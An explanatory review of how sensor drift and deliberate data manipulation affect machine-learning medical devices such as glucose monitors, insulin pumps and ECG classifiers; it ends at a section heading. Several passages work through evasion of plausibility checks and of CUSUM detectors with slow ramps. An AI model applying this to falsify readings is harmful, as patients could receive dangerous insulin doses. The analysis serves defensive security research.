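# Drift and data manipulation in machine-learning-enabled connected medical devices

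## How a sensor reading becomes an automated decision

A connected medical device is a sensor, pump, monitor or app that measures or treats a patient and exchanges data over a network. Together these devices make up the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT). Some of them, including some that consist only of software, are machine-learning-enabled, which means they produce their output with a model trained on past data. Such a device may forecast a diabetic patient's glucose or search a week of heartbeats for a dangerous rhythm.

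The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, publishes a list of those that use artificial intelligence (AI). *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,016 such devices in December 2024, about three quarters of them for radiological imaging. The true number is probably higher because, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the agency identifies devices mainly by AI-related terms in their public documents, so the list can miss a device whose summary never mentions AI.

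All of these devices depend on accurate readings. Readings can go wrong through drift or data manipulation. Drift is a change over time that makes the data, or what they mean, differ from what the model was built on, without anyone intending to mislead it. Data manipulation is the deliberate alteration of the data a model learns from or uses to make decisions. Both enter at particular points, which are easiest to find by following one reading.

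### One glucose reading

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a sensor that a patient wears for a week or two. It sits just under the skin and estimates glucose every few minutes from the interstitial fluid that surrounds the cells. Glucose reaches this fluid later than it reaches the blood, so each reading is an estimate that is slightly out of date. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, write that this delay matters most during meals and exercise, when glucose changes fast.

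The sensor sends the reading to a phone app over Bluetooth. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) traces the rest of the route for a typical machine-learning system. The app plots the reading and passes it over the internet to a cloud server, where the model runs. The model forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from the latest and earlier readings, recent insulin doses, meal times and carbohydrate intake. Some of this data comes from other devices, and the patient types in the rest. The system turns the forecast into an insulin dose and returns it to the app, which either displays it or forwards it to a pump. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop with a new reading every five minutes.

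A little arithmetic shows what an error at the skin does at the pump. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a particular patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the target is 110 mg/dL. A simple correction rule is

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{predicted glucose} - 110}{50}$$

If glucose is really heading for 110 mg/dL, no correction dose is needed. But if the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high and the forecast has the same error, the rule gives one unit of insulin and glucose heads for 60 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) and can be life-threatening. Real systems also subtract insulin still active from earlier doses and cap what they deliver, which limits the harm from a single bad reading. These safeguards are less effective against a long run of readings that all err in the same direction.

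Insulin's delayed action makes a dosing error worse. According to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, rapid-acting insulin starts working in 10–15 minutes and peaks in one to two hours. If a correct reading arrives twenty minutes after a wrong dose, the pump can stop, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working.

Some systems run this loop without the cloud. Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems combine a CGM, a pump and a control algorithm, which typically runs on a smartphone or on the pump itself, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry’s Future*. These systems may still use the cloud for other purposes. For example, the pump described in Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* (2026) uploads treatment data to a cloud platform and receives software updates remotely.

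The parts may also come from different companies. The FDA has authorised sensors, pumps and controllers that patients can mix and match, as the European and American diabetes associations note in *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (2026). For machine-learning devices, Hallajiyan and colleagues write, this means that patients or clinics, who seldom have security expertise, often do the final assembly after the sale. The company that built the model may never learn which sensor supplies its data.

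### Training, inference and updating

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input (say, the last two hours of glucose, insulin and meals) and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Training means choosing $\theta$ so that the model's errors on past records are as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

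Here $y_i$ is the outcome after input $x_i$, such as the glucose level 30 minutes later, and $L$ is a penalty for prediction error, such as the squared difference.

During inference, the trained model takes a new input $x$ and outputs $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$, and the system acts on that output before anyone knows the true value. A glucose forecast can be checked against a reading half an hour later, but that reading usually comes from the same sensor. If the sensor consistently reads 20 mg/dL high, its later readings will seem to confirm forecasts that were 20 mg/dL too high.

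Updating means changing $\theta$ after the device is in use. The FDA's digital health glossary distinguishes a locked model from one capable of continual learning, which has a defined process for changing its behaviour as new data arrive, so the same input may give a different output before and after a change. A locked model can't learn from bad new data, but it also can't adapt as a patient changes. A model that learns from its own users adapts to them but also learns from faulty readings, and the resulting errors remain in $\theta$ after the readings return to normal.

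### The same path for a heartbeat and for a ward

A patch electrocardiogram (ECG) is an adhesive recorder that measures the heart's electrical signal for days at a time. It sends the signal by Bluetooth or the mobile network to software that classifies the heart's rhythms. Mitra and colleagues cite a marketed example, the Cardiologs ECG Analysis Platform, which uses a deep neural network (a model built from many layers of simple calculations) to detect arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms, in traces from portable monitors.

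The network analyzes the shape of the sensor trace, which is easily distorted before it reaches the model. Aziz, Kaçmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, warn that compression alters this shape and that sensor placement can change diagnostic performance even when the model stays the same. They also discuss running part of the analysis on the device when an alert is needed within seconds. This reduces the delay, but a model small enough to fit on the device may miss more cases. A flagged section of the trace is only a detection, which a clinician considers alongside symptoms and earlier records before making a diagnosis.

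A bedside deterioration score estimates the chance that a hospital patient will soon need intensive care or die. Monitors supply heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, nurses enter other observations, and laboratory results arrive as they are completed. The model combines these inputs into a risk estimate, and if it crosses a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or an emergency team. Much of the input depends on staff habits. Nurses take measurements more often when they are worried about a patient, so the frequency of measurement itself carries information, and a new staffing rota can alter the data even if the patients have not changed.

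A model's score is usually judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have a condition above those who do not. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should deteriorate. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

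A model can lose calibration without losing discrimination. Suppose every predicted risk doubles, from 4% to 8% or from 10% to 20%, while patients' actual risks stay the same. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change, but a ward that sends help when predicted risk reaches 15% will get many more alarms.

### Devices that advise and devices that act

The FDA's glossary places products on a spectrum from assistive, meaning they give people information for their own decisions, to autonomous, meaning they perform tasks without human intervention. Insulin products span much of that spectrum. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) announced a phone app that uses CGM data to recommend dose changes to adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. No clinician approves each recommendation, but the patient still injects the insulin.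 At the autonomous end, a MiniMed pump cleared in November adjusts insulin automatically and can deliver correction doses every five minutes (MiniMed, 2026).

The protection that the human step gives depends on what else that person can see. A cardiologist can look at the raw trace, but a patient at home who gets a plausible dose recommendation may have only the sensor reading it was based on, unless they do a finger-prick blood test. Elnawawy and colleagues expect wrong predictions to be much harder to notice in devices that patients use at home without continuous medical supervision. They add that clinicians can struggle too, because healthy and sick bodies vary so much.

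Most marketed pumps that adjust insulin automatically still need input from the user. According to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, automated insulin delivery systems rely on people to announce meals and exercise, which is why their makers call them hybrid closed loops. If a user forgets to announce a meal, the system's data will be wrong even if every sensor is working correctly.

### What runs inside insulin pumps in late 2026

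It would be easy to assume that a pump which forecasts glucose and doses by itself must be running machine learning. Mostly it isn't. Mitra and colleagues stated in 2025 that AID devices then on the market were not machine-learning-enabled, and Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, published at the end of October, still sort the commercial systems into three classes of control algorithm, all of them older than the current wave of AI:

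- Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose, then picks the insulin that keeps the forecast closest to target. CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ work this way.
- Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, in the MiniMed 780G, reacts to the gap $e(t)$ between measured and target glucose: how big it is, how much of it has built up, and how fast it is changing. In symbols, $u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$, where $u$ is the insulin rate and the $K$s are fixed weights.
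- Fuzzy logic, in the MD-Logic system, encodes rules of the kind a clinician might use, such as giving more insulin when glucose is high and rising quickly.

The boundary is less clear than the list suggests. An MPC controller may tune its patient model to the wearer, which is a modest form of learning. Medtrum (2026) markets its controller as "self-learning" because it adapts to individual patterns, but that could describe a few self-adjusting settings as well as a neural network, and the label alone doesn't show which method the controller uses.

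Controllers learned from data have reached clinical trials. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* describes a University of Virginia trial of a neural network that delivered insulin automatically to 15 adults with type 1 diabetes. They spent 20 hours on each of two systems at a hotel. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that glucose stayed in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with an established MPC algorithm, and that the network needed one-sixth of the computation. The trial is fair evidence that a network can control glucose for a day, but it can't show how well the network works in a sensor's second week. One of the sensors that will work with MiniMed's new pump lasts up to 15 days.

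In 2026, Insulet began a pivotal trial, with up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes, of a controller that needs no meal announcements and was "trained on extensive real and simulated patient data." It plans to file with the FDA in 2027 and launch in 2028. As of December 2026, marketed closed-loop systems mostly run conventional control, while machine learning is used in apps that manage diabetes or advise on doses. Mitra and colleagues list five such apps but had to guess which technique most of them use, because manufacturers rarely publish it.

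A pump with a conventional controller is still vulnerable to bad readings. If a PID controller receives a glucose value that is 50 mg/dL too high, it will dose for that value. MPC can also perform worse when its built-in model no longer fits the patient's insulin sensitivity, meals or activity (Al-Dhaleai et al.). However, a fixed controller has no training data that could be corrupted.

### Kinds of drift

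The authors of *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026) take it as likely that the health data behind a medical AI device will change over time. The change can happen in different parts of the data, and a little probability notation keeps the parts separate. Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the patient's true condition or outcome. The pattern a model learns from is the joint distribution

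$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

where $P(x)$ describes which inputs turn up and $P(y \mid x)$ describes what a given input implies.

Input drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of a model's inputs. It occurs, for example, when healthy thirty-year-olds start wearing a patch whose arrhythmia model was trained on elderly cardiac patients. The FDA's glossary calls this data drift and includes changes in patient demographics and data collection methods among its causes.

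Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of an outcome given the inputs. For example, a patient with diabetes starts a course of steroid tablets, which raise glucose. The same breakfast, insulin dose and morning readings now lead to a higher glucose value at eleven o'clock. The inputs are accurate and resemble the training data, but the model's forecast is too low.

Sensor drift is a growing measurement error, as when an ageing glucose sensor reads 5 mg/dL high on Monday and 25 mg/dL high by the weekend. It overlaps with the other two kinds of drift because it shifts the distribution of displayed values and changes what a displayed 150 mg/dL implies about the patient's blood glucose. A separate name is useful because replacing the sensor fixes the problem, while retraining the model usually isn't the right remedy.

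Behavioural drift has no single accepted definition, and the FDA's glossary has no entry for it. The term can refer to a change in a patient, such as someone who sleeps and walks less than they did a month ago. Security engineers apply it to a device or its network traffic, such as an infusion pump that begins to contact a server it has never contacted before. It can also refer to a change in a model's output, such as a deterioration score that raised five alarms a day in spring and raises twelve in autumn. Below, behavioural drift means a change in how a patient, device or model behaves compared with an earlier reference period, and the one that changed is named each time. Behavioural drift is a symptom, and its cause may be illness, a software update, any of the drifts above or an attacker.

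### Kinds of manipulation

False data injection means sending invented or altered readings to a model while it is in use. An attacker can do this without knowing that the model exists, for example by raising every glucose value by a fixed amount between the sensor and the phone.

An evasion attack is aimed at the model itself. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the input, often a small one, that makes a trained model give a wrong output:

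$$f_{\hat\theta}(x + \delta) \neq f_{\hat\theta}(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough to pass unnoticed. An altered ECG trace might look the same to a cardiologist but get a different label from the model. To affect a working device, the attacker also has to get the altered trace onto the data path, so evasion attacks in practice often use false data injection.

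A poisoning attack corrupts training or update data so that the resulting model is wrong. It takes longer to work than an attack during use but can affect many more people. Elnawawy and colleagues judge attacks during use easier because they need fewer false inputs. They found the devices vulnerable to poisoning mostly in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where one set of equipment records many patients and an intruder who kept access long enough could corrupt a large part of the training set.

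### What an attacker can read, alter and know

Whether any of these attacks is realistic depends on the threat model, an explicit list of what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by when they occur in the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a connected medical device, much depends on the attacker's access to data and knowledge of the model.

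An attacker who can both read and alter a patient's data can do more harm than one who can do only one of these. Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of a patient whose glucose meter lets an intruder change its readings and whose phone only lets an intruder view data. The phone holds meal times and recent doses, and an attacker can use these to work out which false glucose values would be physiologically believable and so likely to be accepted as valid input. Assessing the phone alone would make its weakness seem less serious. Seeing the pump's commands also harms nobody directly, but it shows the attacker the effect of each false reading.

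An attacker may know everything about the model, almost nothing, or something in between. A white-box attacker has the parameters and can calculate which small change to the input does the most damage. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that inputs that fool it will also fool the real one. White-box results are best read as a worst case. Researchers usually lack the manufacturers' models too. Elnawawy and colleagues ran their case study on a published glucose predictor because the commercial app's technique was secret.

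A threat model should also state what is assumed to be safe. In that case study, the pump and the cloud server were both secure. The attacker worked entirely through the peripheral devices and their links, so securing the model's own server would not have helped.

### Where each one enters

Sensors, networks and application software are all open to tampering, according to the threat tables in *IoT Health Devices*, a review of security risks in connected health equipment. Drift enters at its own points, but its effects and those of tampering follow most of the same path to an automated decision.

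| Point on the path | Drift | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and sensor | Sensor drift; input drift when new kinds of patient use the device; behavioural drift of the patient | False data injection through interference with the sensor or its built-in software |
| Wireless link and network | Input drift when readings arrive late or go missing more often; behavioural drift of device traffic | False data injection into readings in transit |
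| Phone app or hospital record | Input drift when an update or a new workflow changes how staff or software record values | False data injection through a compromised phone, server or account |
| Model in use | Concept drift | Evasion takes effect here, though the crafted input came in earlier |
| Training and update data | Drifted records shape the next version | Poisoning |
| Dose, alarm or report | Behavioural drift of the model's output becomes visible | Altered commands, which bypass the model |

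Concept drift is in the model's row because no other row fits better. It involves no failure on the path, so an engineer could test every sensor and encrypt every link without finding it. The patient or the treatment has changed, and the change can be detected only by comparing the model's outputs with what later happened. In the sensor's row, by contrast, a fault and an attack can put the same wrong number into the same message.

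## Why drift and manipulation are hard to tell apart

A glucose reading that is 20 mg/dL too high looks the same on a phone whether the sensor is ageing or someone is altering the message. The cause matters because replacing the sensor fixes the fault but doesn't stop an intruder. Statistical tests can often detect that readings have changed but can rarely show whether anyone intended the change. They also miss changes in how readings relate to patients' outcomes unless someone records those outcomes.

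### What the inputs alone can show

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is $P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$. Input drift changes $P(X)$, and concept drift changes $P(Y \mid X)$. A monitoring program can estimate $P(X)$ continuously from incoming inputs, but estimating $P(Y \mid X)$ also requires outcome labels, which are records of what happened to the patients.

Suppose a model predicts deterioration from a single input, whether the patient's heart rate is above 100. In March, 200 of 1,000 patients have a fast heart rate, and 60 of those 200 deteriorate. In April the hospital adopts a better treatment, and only 20 of the 200 deteriorate, so the model now overstates their risk threefold. But 200 in 1,000 patients still have a fast heart rate, so a detector that examines only heart rates receives the same kind of data in both months and is equally likely to raise an alarm in each. Making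 it more sensitive increases the chance of a false alarm in March by as much as the chance of a correct alarm in April. The same argument applies to any detector that uses only the model's inputs.

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) added artificial drift to about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring flagged input drift in every test window and never flagged concept drift that left the input distribution $P(X)$ unchanged. The theory guarantees the second result, so the experiment is more a check on the software than new evidence. The delay in getting labels is the more practical problem. Solozobov notes that clinical outcomes may take years to appear, and a model can keep giving wrong answers for that long before anyone can measure the error.

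Concept drift often leaves traces in the inputs. A patient who starts steroids will have higher glucose readings by the afternoon, which a detector can pick up. An attacker can avoid leaving such traces by replacing today's readings with a recording of an ordinary day last month. The distribution of readings then stays normal, but the readings no longer reflect the patient's real glucose.

| Event | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Visible without labels? |
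|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, healthier people start using the device | Changes | Same | Yes |
| An ageing sensor reads 20 mg/dL high | Changes | Changes | Partly |
| An attacker adds 20 mg/dL to each reading | Changes | Changes | Partly |
| A new treatment lowers risk at the same heart rate | Same | Changes | No |
| An attacker replays an ordinary day's readings | Same | Changes | No |

Each attack in the table has an innocent counterpart that changes the same factors. Nothing in the joint distribution stands for intent.

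Detectors can miss changes in $P(X)$ too. Most compare data from two time windows. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that such a detector misses a change whenever the two windows in every pair it compares have the same overall distribution. If two neighbouring windows each last a week, the detector misses any pattern that repeats weekly, because each window holds one full cycle. They built streams of 1,000 records to exploit these blind spots, ran each set-up 500 times and found them where the theory predicted, with one exception. Many of the hidden changes became obvious when they lengthened the reference window from 100 records to 150, so two detectors with different windows are much harder to fool than one.

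The same blind spot can be useful. On pressure data from a water network, one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, while one-week windows mainly flagged the leak the researchers were looking for. A hospital could use one-week windows to ignore its weekend staffing pattern, but it would then also miss tampering that repeats weekly.

### Evasion within believable limits

An evasion attack looks for the most damaging change to an input that still passes as genuine. As an optimisation problem, this is

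$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i, \quad x+\delta \in C$$

where $L$ measures the model's error, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are again the change and its limit, and $C$ is the set of inputs that a patient's body could plausibly produce.

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest solution, and it ignores $C$. For small changes the error grows almost linearly, at a rate given by its gradient $\nabla_x L$. The largest increase then comes from moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error:

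$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

A toy glucose model uses readings taken five minutes apart and extends the latest trend by ten minutes, with the formula $\hat g = 3g_{\text{now}} - 2g_{\text{before}}$. True readings of 140 and then 145 mg/dL give a forecast of 155. An attacker who can change each reading by at most 5 mg/dL and wants the highest possible forecast would use the gradient of the forecast itself. This gradient is positive for the current reading and negative for the earlier one, so the attacker would raise the current reading to 150 and lower the earlier one to 135, which gives a forecast of 180. Raising both readings by 5 would give only 160.

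Physiology limits the attacker's choices. Glucose can only change so fast, so suppose the app rejects any step of more than 10 mg/dL between readings. The step from 135 to 150 fails that check. The best remaining attack leaves the earlier reading at 140 and raises the current one to 150, for a forecast of 170. This reduces the error from 25 mg/dL to 15. For a patient whose glucose drops 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, the excess dose falls from 0.5 units to 0.3. Other checks tighten $C$ further. For instance, a steep rise with no recorded meal is suspicious, but an attacker who can read the meal log, as in the case that Elnawawy and colleagues described, can wait until a meal is recorded.

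Plausibility checks limit the harm a single false reading can do, and the false readings that pass them resemble ordinary physiology. An attacker can still cause harm by sustaining small errors for days, but an ageing sensor produces similar errors.

Researchers have measured a similar trade-off in malware detection. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a malware classifier paired with a drift detector that sends the 500 most unusual programs to a human analyst. In one dataset, the attacker could alter only 17 of each program's 2,381 features, because the program had to keep working. On that dataset, the success rate against the classifier alone rose from 78% to 100% as the permitted change grew. When one of the detectors was added, success fell once the changes became large, because the altered programs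 no longer resembled anything in the training data. A second detector, which measured distance from the classifier's decision boundary, was weaker against some of these large changes. The percentages won't carry over to heart or glucose signals, but some drift checks probably push attackers towards small changes there too.

### Adding up small changes

One way to catch small changes is to accumulate them. The CUSUM detector, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

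$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k\big), \qquad S(0) = 0$$

Here $x(t)$ is the day's offset from a baseline, in standard deviations, and $k$ is an allowance that the detector subtracts every day so that small offsets don't build up. The detector raises an alarm when $S(t)$ exceeds a threshold $h$. This example uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ and leaves out random noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

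If the readings jump by 2 and stay there, the total grows by 1.5 a day and reaches 6 on day 4, which triggers the alarm. A constant offset of 0.4 never triggers it, because the offset is smaller than the allowance and the total stays at zero.

A ramp that adds 0.1 standard deviations a day lies between these cases. The total stays at zero for five days, until the offset passes 0.5, then grows by 0.1 on day 6, 0.2 on day 7 and so on. It is 4.5 on day 14 and 5.5 on day 15, when the offset is 1.5 standard deviations.

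Real readings are noisy, and noise will eventually trigger an alarm even when nothing has changed. Raising $k$ or $h$ makes false alarms rarer but lets a slow error grow larger without triggering one.

### The adaptation dilemma

A patient who loses weight or starts a new drug may settle at a different average glucose, and a detector with a fixed baseline will then raise alarms until somebody resets the baseline. The obvious remedy is to re-estimate the baseline continually, for example from the previous seven days.

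With that remedy, the ramp never sets off an alarm. On a steady ramp, the average of the previous seven days equals the reading from four days earlier. A ramp of 0.1 a day is therefore at most 0.4 above its baseline, and less in the first week. This is below the allowance of 0.5, so the total stays at zero however far the attacker moves the readings.

| Offset from the original baseline | Fixed baseline | Baseline from the previous seven days |
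|---|---|---|
| Jump of 2 that lasts | Alarm on day 4 | No alarm; the total peaks at 4.7 on day 6 |
| Constant 0.4 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Ramp of 0.1 a day | Alarm on day 15 | No alarm |

Even the lasting jump of 2 now escapes, because the baseline catches up before the total reaches 5.

After 60 days the ramp has reached 6 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of the patient's daily average is 10 mg/dL, the readings are 60 mg/dL too high. The simple correction rule used earlier would then add more than one unnecessary unit of insulin. Many patients replace their glucose sensor every week or two, but an intruder in the phone app can carry the false offset from one sensor to the next.

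If a reading ramps by $r$ a day and its baseline is taken from the previous $w$ days, the difference between them settles at $r(w+1)/2$, so any ramp slower than $2k/(w+1)$ escapes detection. With a seven-day window, that limit is 0.125 standard deviations a day. A 28-day window lowers it to about 0.034 but takes four weeks to adjust to a patient's new normal. The designer can choose how slow a falsification must be to escape, but any baseline that follows genuine gradual change will also follow a false change at the same speed.

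The same dilemma arises on a larger scale with models that update themselves. Some use test-time adaptation, adjusting their parameters during use based on unlabelled incoming data. This can restore accuracy after a sensor or its surroundings change. According to *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), it also lets an attacker who alters some inputs in a batch influence the model's predictions for others in that batch. If a cloud service adapted one model to readings from many patients at once, a compromised sensor on one patient could affect another patient's result.

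Drift detection can even help an attacker poison a classifier's training data. In the malware study, the defender retrained the classifier on the programs that showed the most drift. This is a sensible way to keep up with change, but it also favours an attacker's unusual programs. Yang and colleagues added 100 crafted harmless programs, all correctly labelled, to a training set of more than 22,000. In the most effective version of the attack, the retrained classifier then treated all malware carrying the attacker's hidden pattern as harmless. Evading both the classifier and the drift detector was harder, and with some detectors, adding more poisoned programs made the attack less successful.

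### Adversarial concept drift

Researchers who study data streams use the term "adversarial concept drift" for manipulation that imitates genuine change or hides inside it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) divides it into two types. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts individual records with flipped labels or altered values into the stream. Korycki and Krawczyk don't expect these records to cause a false drift alarm, but the records can slow or distort the model's response to real drift. In concept-based poisoning, the attacker's records form a coherent group that looks like a new pattern. A filter that removes isolated outliers won't remove them, and they can trigger a false alarm and make the model learn the attacker's pattern.

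They tested both kinds of poisoning on 12 data streams of one to nearly ten million records, six of them artificial and six from real sources such as laboratory sensors and network traffic. In the instance-based tests, they flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of records. In the concept-based tests, they inserted between 10 and 100 false concepts of 250 records each. Five established drift detectors worked tolerably when 5% or 10% of labels were false. Above that they began to fail, and in many cases accuracy approached that of random guessing. Under concept-based poisoning, accuracy fell below random guessing with all five detectors.

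The paper's own detector held up much better. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. It gives less weight to records and inputs that look corrupted. Its accuracy did not drop sharply even when a quarter of the labels were false. The accuracy curves are more reliable evidence than the paper's new score, relative loss of robustness. By its formula, that score should be low for a robust detector, but the tables present high values as best.

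These results are hard to apply to medical devices for two reasons. The instance-based "attack" consists of random label flips, which are more like clerical errors than changes an adversary would choose for their effect on the model. The defence also assumes that poisoned records are a small share of the stream and that genuine drift becomes steadily more common. This is reasonable for a hospital model that pools thousands of patients, one of whom has a compromised monitor, but not for a model that learns from a single patient's glucose sensor, because an attacker on the sensor's connection controls every reading.

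Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe an attacker who probes a deployed classifier, learns what it accepts and sends inputs to match. The resulting drift affects only the malicious records, depends on the particular classifier and always lowers its accuracy.

The Predict-Detect defence splits the input features between two models. One makes the predictions, and the other stays hidden. An attacker who has learned to fool the visible model usually won't fool the hidden one, so a rise in disagreement between them signals an attack. A person then labels some recent records so that the system can confirm the loss of accuracy and retrain.

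Predict-Detect was tested on simulated attacks on four datasets, one of which consisted of phishing and harmless web pages. In a stream of 20,000 records from that dataset, with the attack starting halfway, a classifier that never changed averaged 68.9% accuracy, and one that received every correct label averaged 93.8%. Predict-Detect reached 91.3% with labels for 2.5% of the records. An earlier label-free detector, which counts the cases a classifier is unsure about, missed the attack because the simulated attacker had discarded any input likely to be such a case.

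This is good evidence that a hidden second model can reveal an attack. However, the simulation doesn't test whether the method can separate attacks from drift, because it holds the legitimate data constant, so any real change has to be an attack. On a ward, a model that reads the ECG and a hidden one that reads the pulse signal from a finger clip would disagree if someone altered the ECG, but also if an electrode came loose.

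### How far data can show intent

Bayes' rule shows what it would take to infer an attack from the readings. For an attack $A$, a fault or natural drift $F$, and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid F)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(F)}$$

If an attacker produces exactly the readings that an ageing sensor would, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds of an attack. Ageing sensors are surely far more common than attacks, so an attack may remain unlikely even when the data look suspicious. For example, if ageing is 1,000 times as common as attack, and a pattern is ten times as likely under attack as under ageing, the odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of ageing.

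Recent experiments give little reason to treat a drift alarm as a sign of poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned the training stream of five classifiers that learn continuously from Internet of Things network traffic, and ran a drift detector alongside. For one simple tree classifier, the detector raised 13 alarms with no poisoning and 13 when 40% of the labels were false. When every label was false, accuracy fell from 94% to 6%, and the number of alarms fell to 10. They conclude that observed drift does not prove poisoning.

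They also checked whether individual alarms coincided with poisoned records. None did in the label-flipping trials, and one of 24 did in the best-known noise trial. With 40% of that trial's records poisoned, about ten alarms should have matched by chance, so the matching procedure may have missed some. The result also comes from a single dataset with no medical readings, so the alarm counts are stronger evidence.

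In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that any successful poisoning attack must leave a detectable trace. They reason that poisoned records can change a model's behaviour only if they differ statistically from clean ones, and that a test can find this difference more often than guessing would. On two image datasets, their test came within about a percentage point of the best existing methods.

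The proof covers attacks that plant a hidden trigger in data labelled with a fixed set of classes. It assumes that the order of the records doesn't matter. The paper explicitly excludes time series and the prediction of continuous quantities, and glucose forecasting involves both. Even if someone extended the test to glucose data, it wouldn't show whether a change was deliberate, because natural drift also makes new records differ from old ones. Researchers already use tests of the same family to detect ordinary distribution shift.

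The data can provide some evidence of intent when extra assumptions hold, such as that attacks are rare and intermittent or that legitimate data do not drift, but a patient attacker can violate both assumptions.

### Evidence from outside the data

Evidence that the attacker doesn't control can change the odds of drift versus manipulation. For example, a patient's displayed glucose may have risen by 1 mg/dL a day for a month.

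A finger-prick test measures blood glucose independently of the worn sensor. If it agrees with the display, the readings are right and the patient has changed. If it disagrees, the readings are wrong, provided the patient hasn't just eaten or exercised, because glucose in the fluid under the skin then lags behind glucose in the blood. The test doesn't show why the readings are wrong. A second worn sensor adds less information if it is the same make and age, because both may drift together. It provides almost no protection against tampering if both sensors send their readings through the same compromised phone.

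Device logs help to locate the error. If the value stored on the sensor matches the one on the phone, the error arose at the sensor, through ageing, poor placement or interference with the sensor itself. If the values differ, the number changed after it left the sensor, which ageing can't explain. Suppose such a mismatch is 1,000 times as likely under tampering as under a fault. In the example above, odds of 100 to 1 for a fault would become 10 to 1 for an attack. The factor of 1,000 is probably too high, because software bugs can also corrupt numbers in transit, and the right figure depends on how common such bugs are.

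When the error starts and stops also helps identify its cause. If it disappears when the patient fits a new sensor, the old one was probably at fault. If it persists, the cause lies further along the data path, and the logs may record a software update, a newly paired device or an unfamiliar login on the day it began. A faulty update that reached thousands of patients at once would shift all their readings together. That pattern makes a bug more likely than an attack on one person, although an attacker who compromised the manufacturer's server could also produce it.

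Logs are evidence only if the intruder couldn't edit them. If a phone is compromised, its log is no more reliable than its readings, so the useful copy is the one stored on the sensor or pump.

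## Laboratory tests on sensors, wireless links and monitors

The false readings described so far have been worked examples. Security researchers have also produced real ones in laboratory tests, where they tried to change what medical equipment measured, sent or displayed.

Laboratory tests can show that someone can alter a reading on a particular device, at a particular distance, with particular equipment, but not how often this happens in hospitals or homes, because the researchers decide when to attack. Almost all of these tests end at the reading, the display or the pump's output, with no machine-learning model or patient connected, so whether the false reading would mislead a model or harm someone has to be inferred.

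### What encryption can't protect

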